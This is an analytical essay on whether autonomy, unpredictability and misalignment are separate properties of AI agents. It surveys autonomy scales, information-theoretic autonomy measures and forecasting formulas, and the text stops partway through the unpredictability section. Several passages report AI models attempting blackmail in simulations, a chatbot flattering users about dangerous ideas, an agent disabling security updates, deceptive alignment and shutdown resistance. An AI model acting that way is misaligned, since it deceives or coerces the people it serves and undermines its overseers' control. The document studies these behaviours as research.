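# Autonomy, unpredictability and misalignment in AI agents: three separate properties

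## Why the three properties are run together

An AI agent is a computer system that senses its surroundings and chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal. For example, a programmer might ask one to fix a payment page that rejects cards from foreign banks. The agent reads the code, edits a few files, runs the company's tests, reads the error messages and tries again, until the tests pass or it stops and asks for help. Its surroundings are files and error messages, its actions are edits and commands, and its goal came from the programmer. Such jobs are now routine. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

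Autonomy, unpredictability and misalignment are separate properties, and an agent can have any of them without the others. People who worry about agents tend to cite all three together, and much of the discussion treats them as a single property.

An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. In the repair job, the principal is the programmer or the programmer's company, and the two may not want exactly the same thing.

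*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is something an agent can do, from a propensity, which is something it tends to do. The repair agent has the capability to delete a failing test, since it can edit any file. A list of its skills wouldn't show whether it has a propensity to do so when the real fault is hard to find. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also distinguishes having a capability from successfully showing it, so an agent that fails an exercise may still have the skill.

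Capabilities and propensities also have to be measured differently. A more capable agent is more likely to succeed at a task of a given difficulty, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. A repair agent with no caution breaks the payment page, while one with far too much never changes any code. Romero and colleagues put 28 propensities on a scale from −3 to +3, including risk aversion, altruism and the habit of answering like an expert without the necessary knowledge. Each test question has a range on that scale. If nothing else affects the answer, an agent should succeed when its own level is within the range and fail when it is outside. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that evaluators have concentrated on capabilities and have mostly measured propensities by crude averages because they lacked a proper model. That may be partly why people turn to another property,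 such as autonomy, when they want to describe what an agent tends to do.

The three properties can now have working definitions:

- Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person directing or approving its steps.
- Unpredictability is how badly a stated observer, with stated information and resources, forecasts a stated feature of the agent's behaviour.
- Misalignment is an agent's tendency to pursue something other than what its principal wants.

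The three properties describe different things. Autonomy is an arrangement between the agent and the people around it. The company can change it in an afternoon, without changing the underlying model, by requiring a programmer to approve every edit. (Some fields instead use the word to mean a kind of self-determination, and attempts to grade autonomy into levels also differ.) Unpredictability depends on who is forecasting. An engineer who has watched five hundred repairs will predict the same agent's behavior better than a new customer will. Misalignment is a tendency to act in ways that conflict with somebody's wishes.

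### The chain of reasoning

If the three are so different, why do they keep turning up as one? Mostly because a plausible argument connects them. In its strict form it runs:

1. The less a person supervises an agent, the more often the agent meets situations that nobody foresaw.
2. In situations that nobody foresaw, nobody can predict what the agent will do.
3. Nobody can align an agent whose behaviour nobody can predict.
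4. Therefore nobody can align an autonomous agent.

The repair job shows why the argument is appealing. The company leaves the agent to work overnight. At 2 a.m., a bank changes its card system, and the tests begin to fail for a reason unrelated to the website. No instruction covers this. The company cannot predict what the agent will have done by morning, so, according to the argument, it has no grounds for thinking that the agent will have done what the company wanted.

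Writers on AI risk mostly state the argument in pieces, and in weaker terms. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio: "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight." Bengio contrasts chatbots, which have a person in the loop, with agents that work on a problem for hours or days. His statement follows almost directly from the definition above, because autonomy means acting without that direction and approval. The substantive claim is the argument's next step, that less oversight brings surprises.

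McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, come closest to setting out the whole chain. They reviewed 172 papers on alignment and judged autonomy to be one of the most prominent reasons researchers give for working on it. As people grant agents more autonomy, they write, the states an agent can reach and the paths between them soon become too numerous for anyone to consider. Designers then fail to anticipate how the agent will solve a problem, including by exploiting loopholes in its reward measure. But their last step is weaker than premise 3. They write that unpredictability "obscures the scale of risk that misalignment presents", which is a real difficulty for a company but doesn't show that the risk is large.

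The same review also shows how loosely the word "autonomy" can be used. McKinlay and colleagues summarise the concern about autonomy by quoting a passage according to which alignment gets harder with an agent's intellectual capacity, the breadth of actions open to it and the breadth of the domain in which it works. The passage doesn't mention supervision, so it would also fit a highly capable agent with many tools and a programmer approving every step. And since the review collects researchers' motives, it is good evidence of what they fear but offers little evidence that they are right.

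Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the more control a user cedes to an agent, the more risks to people arise. They examined how values such as accuracy, consistency and safety fare as the agent gains control. Their remarks on consistency support the step from autonomy to unpredictability, since the more control an agent has, the less a human's programming or guidance determines what happens. They make a different claim about misalignment, that full autonomy may compound the harm. An agent that pursues the wrong goal does more damage when nobody is watching, but the lack of oversight need not be why it pursues that goal. They sorted statements from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, a method that can show how autonomy might raise a risk but not by how much.

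*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building smarter-than-human general AI, places AI systems on two axes, level of autonomy and type of alignment, and calls them "not entirely independent". Passive and obedient systems tend to be more predictable, and autonomous ones less so. The alignment axis runs from systems that obey their user to "sovereign" systems that follow their own goals and constraints while still serving humanity broadly. It does not run from aligned to misaligned, so a system at either end may be aligned with somebody. The essay also allows exceptions to the trend. It describes an obedient autonomous agent as a concept "in tension", but a footnote adds that systems that go against the trend are interesting and useful for that reason.

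Fewer writers openly defend premise 3, that unpredictability rules out alignment. Aguirre comes close when he asks how anyone could control something that they can neither understand nor predict, though he is writing about control, and about superhuman systems. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), a paper on autonomous robots, requires, as a first criterion, that alignment and safety mechanisms make a system's unpredictable functioning predictable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that many weird and unpredictable things can go wrong in training, and that misalignment is therefore a real risk. But in the same passage he rejects the view that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles.

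### One heading for several properties

People run the three properties together as much by how they classify risks as by how they argue about them. Amodei's essay lists five kinds of danger and puts questions about the goals and intentions of AI systems, which are questions about alignment, under "Autonomy risks". *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) has a category called "Autonomy and Control Risks" that includes loss of oversight, resistance to shutdown and deceptive alignment, where an agent behaves safely under evaluation and pursues other objectives in use. An agent could be deceptively aligned even while a person approved each of its steps, and it would still be classified as an autonomy risk.

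Unpredictability is also run together with misalignment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber agencies from five countries, defines "behaviour risks" as the ways in which agents may act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable. It lists goal misalignment and unpredictable behaviour separately, but its entry on misalignment opens with agents that pursue objectives in ways their developers did not anticipate. Its example is an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and might disable security updates to avoid reboots. This would surprise the operator the first time, but the agent would be just as misaligned after the operator had come to expect it.

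*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, combines misalignment and unpredictability in the claim that AI systems "pursue unintended goals via unpredictable actions". Its evidence is a version of ChatGPT that began flattering its users, even about dangerous ideas, and simulations in which leading models with conflicting goals sometimes attempted blackmail. The simulations fit both parts of the claim well, but the flattery fits only the first, because a chatbot that praises whatever it reads is easy to predict. Striking cases probably cause much of the confusion, because people generalise from the incidents they remember, and these tend to show all three properties at once.

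Sometimes the merging is deliberate and harmless in its original context. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, and explains that its experiments vary only autonomy while holding efficacy, generality and goal complexity fixed. Within those experiments, more agency means more autonomy. Outside them, the other components of agency also vary, so a reader who adopts the usage without the explanation will be misled.

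Authors who want to separate these properties can do so without much difficulty. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes two failures and calls only the second misalignment. In the first, Anthropic's model Claude had uneven competence, in ways that were difficult to anticipate. In the second, an agent identified its goal correctly but pursued it by coercion and blackmail, which no reasonable user would have intended.

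### What it means for properties to come apart

Two properties are separate if something can have one without the other, even when they are strongly correlated. Suppose a regulator examines 100 agents, 50 with high autonomy and 50 with low, and finds that 40 of the high-autonomy agents are unpredictable but only 10 of the low-autonomy ones are. The correlation is 0.6, so knowing that an agent is highly autonomous is a good reason to expect it to be unpredictable. But the other 10 high-autonomy agents are predictable, and even one such agent would refute the claim that autonomy implies unpredictability. A rule that used autonomy as its test for unpredictability would misjudge those 10 agents and the 10 unpredictable low-autonomy agents, a total of 20 in 100.

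If every autonomous agent is unpredictable and every unpredictable agent is misaligned, then every autonomous agent is misaligned. This reasoning can fail when the premises are only tendencies. Take the same 100 agents, and suppose that 30 of the 50 unpredictable ones are misaligned, 20 of them autonomous and 10 supervised, while all the predictable agents are aligned. Most autonomous agents are then unpredictable (80%), and most unpredictable agents are misaligned (60%), yet only 20 of the 50 autonomous agents (40%) are misaligned. Aguirre, Mitchell and colleagues, and McKinlay and colleagues mostly assert tendencies, which are not enough to show that every autonomous agent is misaligned.

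Three properties, each high or low, give eight combinations. One genuine case of each is enough to show that no property implies another and that no two imply the third, so an agent that is both autonomous and unpredictable need not be misaligned. High and low are matters of degree, and predictability depends on what one tries to forecast. *Acceptable Misalignment* cites the observation that animals act unpredictably in a predictable manner. A rider, for example, may know that horses bolt but not when a particular horse will. In the table, the observer is whoever owns or uses the agent, and the feature to forecast is the one named in the example. Some entries are real systems, and others, such as the travel assistant and the uptime agent, are illustrations. The water clock barely counts as an agent.

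| | Low misalignment | High misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomy, low unpredictability | The ancient water clock that Mitchell and colleagues describe, whose regulator keeps the flow constant with nobody attending | An uptime agent that disables every security update, as its operator has learned to expect |
| High autonomy, high unpredictability | A top chess program that plays to win, unattended, with moves its owner cannot forecast | A model that works alone in a simulated company and sometimes, but not always, attempts blackmail |
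| Low autonomy, low unpredictability | A travel assistant that always proposes the cheapest direct flight and waits for a yes | A chatbot that flatters its user whatever the user proposes |
| Low autonomy, high unpredictability | A coding assistant that drafts a different working repair on each run and leaves the choice to a programmer | A chatbot that now and then, without warning, threatens the person typing |

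## Autonomy: freedom from supervision and self-determination

"Autonomy" has at least four meanings in writing about agents. People who grade self-driving cars mean freedom from supervision. Control theorists mean that a system follows a fixed law and takes no input from outside. In information theory, autonomy is how far a system's own past determines its next state, and in philosophy it is self-government. The repair agent that works through the night is autonomous in the first sense, because nobody supervises it, but a control theorist wouldn't call it autonomous, because it reads error messages the whole time.

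### Freedom from supervision

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, a person does the whole job. At the middle levels, the computer picks an action and either waits for approval or gives the person time to stop it. At the highest level, the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone.

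The Society of Automotive Engineers later graded driving automation from 0 to 5. A level 2 car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car handles all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 nobody needs to intervene under those conditions, and at level 5 nobody needs to intervene anywhere. A level 4 car in its home city has no more supervision than a level 5 car. The level 5 car can drive in more places, so the last step of the scale measures capability more than supervision.

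*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels of driving automation to AI agents in general. The scale runs from A.0, where a system can act only as its principal dictates, to A.5, where it can perform all tasks without oversight. An A.3 agent handles most tasks but relies on its principal for critical decisions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't regard A.5 as a desirable goal unless the agent's reach is contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned. This exception implies that a fully autonomous agent can be aligned.

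Their scale has the same weakness as the driving levels, because it grades what an agent *can* do without oversight. Suppose the repair agent could do the whole job alone, but the company makes it wait for approval of every critical edit. It would fit A.5 by its ability but A.3 by how it operates. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, which is freedom from outside constraint, and positive freedom, which they explain as the capacity to pursue goals without assistance. The repair agent has only positive freedom, because it needs no help but still has an overseer. The scale has no separate place for such an agent.

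*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) avoids much of this ambiguity by grading the user's role instead. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. The paper describes five user roles and illustrates each with the same example, a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

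| User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans the work and runs the searches. The agent suggests search terms and summarises documents on request. |
| Collaborator | The user and the agent edit a shared plan and divide the tasks. The user can take over any of them. |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which literature to explore further. The user can comment and pause it, but not take control. |
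| Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for obstacles and sign-offs, such as a login screen or the format of the report. |
| Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

Every row has the same model, tools, computer and request. Only the arrangement with the user changes, which is why Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can have a lot if its task is simple and well defined. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency but may run unsupervised all day, while an agent with many tools may keep stopping to ask for feedback.

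The claim is most convincing for agents with little autonomy, because a developer can block every edit until the user clicks a button to approve it. An agent with more freedom often has to decide when to ask, and Feng and colleagues point out that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may not reliably know which actions are consequential. How much supervision it gets then depends partly on its own judgement and partly on the user. They warn that some approvers lose interest and click yes to everything, which really makes them observers. A developer can therefore design an agent for a particular level of autonomy but cannot guarantee that level in use.

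In this framework, the user can be another AI agent. If one AI checks another at every step, the AI being checked has low autonomy on the five-level scale, even if no person has looked at its work for a month. But it is highly autonomous under the definition in which only a person's direction or approval counts. A company that reports a "supervised" agent should therefore say whether the supervisor is a person or another AI.

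Feng and colleagues' proposed test of autonomy reintroduces capability as a factor. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds approvals, then consultation and so on, until the agent's success rate passes a threshold. The least involvement needed to pass determines the agent's level. Suppose the threshold is 80%. An agent that succeeds on 85% of the tasks alone is at the observer level, while one that succeeds on 60% alone and 82% with a user's approvals is one level lower. Yet a company could deploy both behind the same approval button and supervise them equally closely. The test measures how much help each agent needs, which is useful to know, but the framework set out to grade a design decision.

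In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil propose two scales. They model these on an ordinary company, where an employee may be fully able to do a job but still need approval first. One scale, from C1 to C5, grades what an agent can do, and the other, from A1 to A5, grades what the company allows it to do. At A1, a person calls the agent for each task. At A2, the agent only advises, and at A3 it acts under supervision. At A4, people set goals and constraints but no longer approve individual steps, and at A5 they set only policies.

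A reviewer first assesses the agent's capability, which limits its permission, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. The reviewer then considers whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, moves to a lower level. The risk depends largely on whether people can undo the agent's actions. Zheng and colleagues regard a coding agent's changes to a version-controlled repository as reversible, but not an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process. They applied the framework to a data engineering agent that the company uses, and deliberately gave it less autonomy than its capability allowed.

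These two scales are clearer than a single one, but the permission scale still combines several things. As it rises, supervision falls, the scope of the work grows from one task to a whole organisation, and mistakes become harder to reverse. The ancient water clock, which regulates its own flow unattended, does not fit this scale well. It could hardly rank above C1, so its ceiling is A1, where agents act only when a person calls them, yet it runs for days without a call. However, Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which fits the clock better than their table of ceilings does.

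### A fixed law with no outside input

In control theory and the study of dynamical systems, "autonomous" describes an equation. Let *x* be the state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. The system is autonomous if its rate of change depends on *x* alone:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*)

The pendulum is no longer autonomous if somebody pushes it or shortens its string on a daily schedule. The equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*, *t*), where *u* is the outside input and *t* is time.

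*An information-theoretic approach to self-organisation* (2018) describes the intuition behind autonomy as the absence of any architect or "mastermind" who controls the system from outside. Its formal condition is that the system develops the same way from a given state whenever it starts. The paper calls this condition necessary. It may not be sufficient, because a system under constant outside control can also meet it. For example, a pump that forces water through a pipe at constant pressure controls the flow from outside, but the flow is the same whichever day it begins.

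In control theory, a system is autonomous if it has no outside input, which has almost nothing to do with supervision. A sealed pendulum is autonomous even if an inspector watches every swing, while a drone that flies alone for a week is not, because the wind pushes on it. An engineer can also make a system autonomous by drawing a larger boundary around it. A heater that responds to the temperature of a room has an outside input, but the heater and a perfectly insulated room together have none. Some autonomous systems are chaotic, which makes them hard to forecast far ahead.

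Researchers who build causal models use "autonomy" in a related way, to describe one mechanism inside a larger system. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a mechanism is autonomous if the law that turns its inputs into its output stays fixed while the inputs vary, whatever anyone does to the rest of the system. An AI model roughly meets this definition once its developer has stopped training it, whether a programmer checks all of its steps or none. According to the paper, this stability allows researchers to predict what a hypothetical change would do, so autonomy in this sense makes prediction easier.

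### Self-determination, measured in bits

In *Autonomy* (2008), Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost noted that few people had tried to quantify this basic concept, and proposed a measure of it. They used information theory, which measures uncertainty, or entropy, in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, a system equally likely to be in any of four states has 2 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. The mutual information between two things is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other.

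Their measure is the mutual information between a system's successive states, given the history of its environment. Written as a difference, with *H* for uncertainty, it is:

*A* = *H*(next state, given the environment) − *H*(next state, given the environment and the current state)

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) describes a measure of autonomy with two requirements. First, outside factors must not control the system, so knowing the environment alone should leave a lot of uncertainty about what comes next. Second, the system must determine itself, so also knowing its current state should remove that uncertainty.

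For example, a clock might have four positions and move forward one position at each tick. An observer who doesn't know where it started has 2 bits of uncertainty about its position, because all four positions are equally likely no matter how much the observer knows about the room. Looking at the clock once removes all of that uncertainty, so the score is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

A fair coin tossed repeatedly scores 1 − 1 = 0. Knowing the state of the room leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next toss, and knowing the last toss as well doesn't reduce it. A display that copies, one tick late, the random numbers from a machine beside it scores 0 − 0 = 0, because anyone who has seen the machine's latest number already knows what the display will show next, without looking at the display.

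So a system has autonomy on this measure only if its own past helps to predict its future. This is nearly the reverse of the popular argument that autonomy makes an agent unpredictable. A random system has no autonomy on this measure, even if nobody supervises it.

A high score doesn't require perfect predictability, though. If a coin toss decides at each tick whether the four-position clock moves or sticks, the clock scores 2 − 1 = 1 bit. A clock with sixteen positions and the same fault scores 4 − 1 = 3 bits, more than the perfect clock with four. A broken clock that always shows the same position is perfectly predictable but scores 0. Predicting a system also requires seeing its state, so an outsider who can't see the clock face may find the perfect four-position clock quite unpredictable, even though it has 2 bits of autonomy.

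The measure works less well when a system affects its surroundings. Suppose the four-position clock controls a row of lamps that show where it was one tick ago. The lamps are part of the environment, and the clock's next position can be predicted from them, so its score falls from 2 bits to 0 even though it still runs itself. For a system with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment and using the mutual information between successive states, usually written *A\**. The clock scores 2 bits on this measure.

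*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) shows how the two versions are related. The system and its environment together provide information about the system's next state. Some of this information may be available from either one alone, and *A\** attributes this overlap to the system, while *A* attributes it to the environment. Other information may be available only from the two in combination, and this counts towards *A* but not *A\**. The table gives all values in bits and uses only the environment's latest state.

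| System | Uncertainty given the environment | Uncertainty given its own state as well | *A* | *A\** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock with four positions, start unknown | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The same clock, moving or sticking by coin toss | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Display that copies random numbers from one to four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Display that copies a separate four-position clock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
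| Light switch that somebody flips or leaves alone at random | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows are awkward because both systems are driven from outside but still score above zero. A display that only copies a clock scores 2 bits on *A\**, because the clock is so regular that the display's own past predicts its future. The light switch scores 1 bit on *A*, even though someone else works it, because an observer needs to know both the switch's position and the person's action to predict the result. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that such cases remain a problem, since the result can't be attributed to the system or the environment alone.

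Anil Seth's version, in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), is easier to apply to continuous data such as brain recordings. In Granger causality, a statistical idea from economics, one series of measurements "Granger-causes" another if its past improves forecasts of the other. Seth defines a variable as autonomous to the extent that its own past improves forecasts of its future, beyond what the past of its environment provides. In a model of predators and prey, he found that evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy.

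To calculate the score, a researcher fits one regression with only the environment's past and another that adds the variable's own past, then takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances. If the errors have a variance of 4 without the variable's own past and 1 with it, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. If its own past doesn't help, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, show that for normally distributed variables, Granger causality is exactly twice the corresponding information measure. The same reasoning applies to autonomy, so a score of 1.39 corresponds to 1 bit on Bertschinger and colleagues' scale. Despite the name, these methods measure forecasting. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) objects that Granger causality is not strictly causal and that the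 result depends on the regression method and the researcher's choice of variables.

Barrett and colleagues describe the intuition behind Seth's measure as "self determination", which is a better name than "autonomy" for what all these formulas measure. None of them includes human supervision. If a programmer approves each of the repair agent's edits, the programmer counts as part of the environment, as an error message does.

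Albantakis's experiments show that an agent can be free from supervision and have almost no self-determination. She studied tiny neural networks that had evolved in a computer simulation to follow a path marked with turn symbols. In one version of the task the symbols kept a fixed meaning, and in two others the meaning varied, so a network had to remember it. All 50 networks that evolved for the fixed version completed the path perfectly without any supervision, but their self-determination was about 0 bits, because what they had recently sensed was enough to predict their next state. The networks that needed a memory scored about 1 bit.

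Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, applied the same measures to agents in training. One agent collected food on a grid of 25 squares, and another had to memorise and repeat a sequence of actions. They used *A\** for the food collector, because it affects its environment by eating, and *A* for the other, which doesn't affect its environment. Some components of these scores correlated strongly with the agents' reward and with their behaviour when the researchers disturbed their observations. That makes self-determination potentially useful to measure during training, but the scores don't measure how closely people supervise an agent.

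### Where the system ends

All of these measures require someone to decide what counts as the system and what counts as its environment. In an earlier working paper, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues admitted that their analysis called into question the "seemingly innocent system-environment distinction" with which they had begun. They also asked who or what is responsible for an observed effect. The published version repeats both doubts.

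The display that copies a clock scores 0 bits on *A* when the clock is outside the boundary. If the observer draws the boundary around both, the pair scores 2 bits, though neither device has changed. Krakauer and colleagues prove that enlarging a system can never lower its score on either version of the measure. To find a system's natural edge, they suggest adding components only as long as these improve predictions of the system's future. But two unrelated clocks, each with four positions, score 4 bits when treated as one system. Albantakis raises a similar concern about several related measures, which may give much the same result for a set of independent modules as for one unified system.

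The choice of boundary has practical consequences for an AI agent. The repair agent consists of a trained model, software that gives the model its instructions, a file of notes from earlier repairs, and some tools. If the notes are inside the boundary, the agent's past may explain much of what it does next, whereas if they are outside, the same behaviour looks like a response to its surroundings. Two evaluators who draw the boundary differently could therefore report different autonomy scores for the same agent without either making a mistake.

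The result also depends on how much of the environment's history the calculation includes. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), a summary of the research, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. But most of what a system remembers came from its environment. Albantakis suspects that the 1 bit in her experiment was a memory of a past symbol, and that it might vanish if the calculation included more of what the network had sensed. With a long enough history, she writes, the measure may capture only random noise from within the system. She thinks this goes too far, because memory frees an agent from responding only to the present.

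Another objection is that the scores depend on which states an observer happens to see. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) points out that the observed states depend on how the system and its environment started and how long they have been running, and recommends measuring causal mechanisms instead. For example, if an observer knows where the four-position clock started and counts the ticks, no uncertainty is left to remove, so the score drops from 2 bits to 0 even though the mechanism hasn't changed.

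Bertschinger and colleagues' own remedy is a causal version of the measure, for cases where the researcher knows how the parts interact. Someone who only watches the clock and its lamps sees them move in step and can't tell which drives the other, but could find out by holding the lamps still and checking whether the clock keeps moving. Albantakis computed a causal version for her networks and found that it varied considerably between networks that had evolved for the same task, whereas the original measure hardly depended on how a network was built. So two agents that behave identically may differ in how far they determine themselves, and an evaluator who sees only their behaviour couldn't tell.

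### Self-government

Philosophers have usually meant something more demanding by autonomy. For Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous when it gives itself the law it follows, and heteronomous when the law comes from elsewhere, including from a person's own appetites. Bertschinger and colleagues borrowed this vocabulary when they required "non-heteronomy" of an autonomous system. Kant denied that a free will is a lawless one. A shopkeeper who gives every customer the right change on principle is acting autonomously, and her customers can predict what she will do. A shopkeeper who does the same only for fear of losing trade is just as predictable, but he isn't acting autonomously in Kant's sense.

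Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that self-government depends on a person's attitudes to their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to act on that desire. If they give in to the craving, they act on a desire they reject, however predictably they do so. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise this tradition by comparing a dog, which simply eats when it is hungry, with a person, who can ask why they eat under stress and adopt a policy of doing it less. Someone who keeps to such a policy becomes more self-governing and also easier to predict.

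On either account, acting reliably from one's own principles counts as autonomy, whether or not one is supervised. An accountant with firm principles can be autonomous even if a manager must sign off on every payment, while having no supervisor doesn't make a compulsive gambler autonomous.

People disagree about whether an AI agent can govern itself in this way, partly because its principles come from its developer's training. But people get many of their own principles from their parents, so the origin of a principle can't be the whole objection. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the question by describing agents without assuming that they have mental states like a person's. If an agent could govern itself, this could directly affect its alignment. It might refuse an instruction on principle and so pursue something other than what its principal wanted, even if a person approved every step. It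 might equally well have principles that its principal shares.

### Definitions that include surprise

Some definitions of an agent imply a link between autonomy and unpredictability. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes agentic systems as able to take actions that consistently contribute towards goals over an extended period, "without their behavior having been specified in advance". Because the steps haven't been written down, nobody can predict them just by reading the instructions. On this definition, a system that followed a complete list of prewritten steps wouldn't be agentic, even if it ran for years without supervision.

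The definition includes only one, mild kind of unpredictability, in which the agent's actions are hard to predict but the outcome is easy to predict. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help baking a good chocolate cake that evening. The agent works out the ingredients, finds sellers and has everything delivered with a printed recipe. The user couldn't have said beforehand which shop the flour would come from, but could be fairly confident that it would arrive. The word "consistently" makes the predictable outcome part of the definition too, and their list of the components of agenticness also includes how *reliably* a system achieves its goals with limited human intervention.

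Behaviour can be predictable even when the user did not specify it. If an agent has bought from the cheapest shop fifty times, its user can predict the next purchase, even if no instruction mentioned price. The surprising behaviour in the white paper comes from an agent that buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan when a user outside Japan asks it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. Shavit and colleagues present this as a failure of reliability and of alignment with the user. The purchase is hardly an example of the consistent progress towards a goal that makes a system agentic.

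Lassiter and Bent (2026) find in *Defining AI Agents* that the term "agent" still has no standard meaning, and that even the leading companies emphasise different properties. OpenAI now defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition covers models that direct their own processes and use of tools, so it concerns who chooses the method. An agent could fit Anthropic's definition even if a programmer approved every step, but it is harder to see how that agent would be accomplishing anything independently, as OpenAI's definition requires.

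Two older definitions in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's collection have different implications for alignment. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser wrote in 1997 that an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", which could easily conflict with what its principal wants. Two years later, Michael Wooldridge defined agents as systems capable of autonomous action "in order to meet their design objectives". An agent that acts alone against its designer's wishes easily meets the first definition but hardly meets the second.

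## Unpredictability: of what, to whom and how far ahead

The claim that the repair agent is unpredictable cannot be checked unless it specifies what is being predicted, who is predicting it and how far ahead. Changing any of these can reverse the answer. The programmer may have no idea which file the agent will open next, yet be 95% sure that the payment page will work by morning. Experienced observers will predict the agent's behavior better than new ones, and everyone will predict its next command better than its two-hundredth.

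### The lowest loss a forecaster can reach

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Zhou and colleagues, puts all of this into one formula:

*Q* = min E[*S*(*p̂*(*V*, given *H*), *v*)], taking the minimum over every forecaster *p̂* in the family *F*

*V* is the feature to forecast *h* steps ahead, such as whether a car arrives safely, and *H* is the history so far. The forecaster *p̂* uses that history to assign probabilities to the possible values of *V*. The scoring rule *S* compares the forecast with the actual result *v* to give a loss, and E averages the losses. The family *F* contains only forecasters that fit a fixed budget, which might limit their computing power, their data or the number of facts they use. Unpredictability, *Q*, is the lowest average loss that any forecaster in *F* can reach.

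The scoring rule should give forecasters their best average score when they state the true probabilities. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. The best forecast is 0.7, which scores 0.09 when the coin lands heads and 0.49 when it lands tails, an average of 0.21. Always forecasting 0.5 gives an average of 0.25, and always forecasting 1 gives 0.30. If the tosses are truly random, no amount of resources can bring the expected score below 0.21.

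Zhou and colleagues illustrate the role of the budget with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, all with a success rate of 62.5%. Car A's results depend on how winding the road is, and car B's on how foggy it is. For C and D, a forecaster needs both facts. No simple function of the two facts captures when E and F fail, and their failures may have no pattern at all. If every journey either succeeds or fails, a passenger who knows only the average loses about 0.23 per forecast with any of the six. A passenger who looks at a map first can do much better with car A but gains little with car B. Most tests report the average success rate, which doesn't distinguish between these cars. Yet the owner of car A could avoid winding roads to keep it within its operating envelope, the conditions in which forecasters expect it to work acceptably.

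A low *Q* does not mean that a system works well, since a car that failed on every journey would score 0. Nor does it mean that anyone can foresee the failures. An agent that succeeds in 99% of its jobs has a Brier loss of at most 0.0099, even if nobody can tell which jobs will fail. The formula also describes the best forecaster in the family, and a real observer may do worse. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* mostly concerns forecasts of success or safety, but *V* could also be the agent's next action, and *Q* may then be completely different.

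### Randomness, sensitivity and limited computing power

Forecasts fail for at least three reasons, each with its own remedy. The most familiar is randomness. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the software around it picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. At a "temperature" setting of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

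In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same input. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of this to the way servers process several requests together. The size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so the rest of the output can differ too. This variation looks random to customers because they can't see who else is using the server. The operator can remove it with software that gives the same result in any batch, and can make the random choice of tokens repeatable by fixing the random number generator's starting number.

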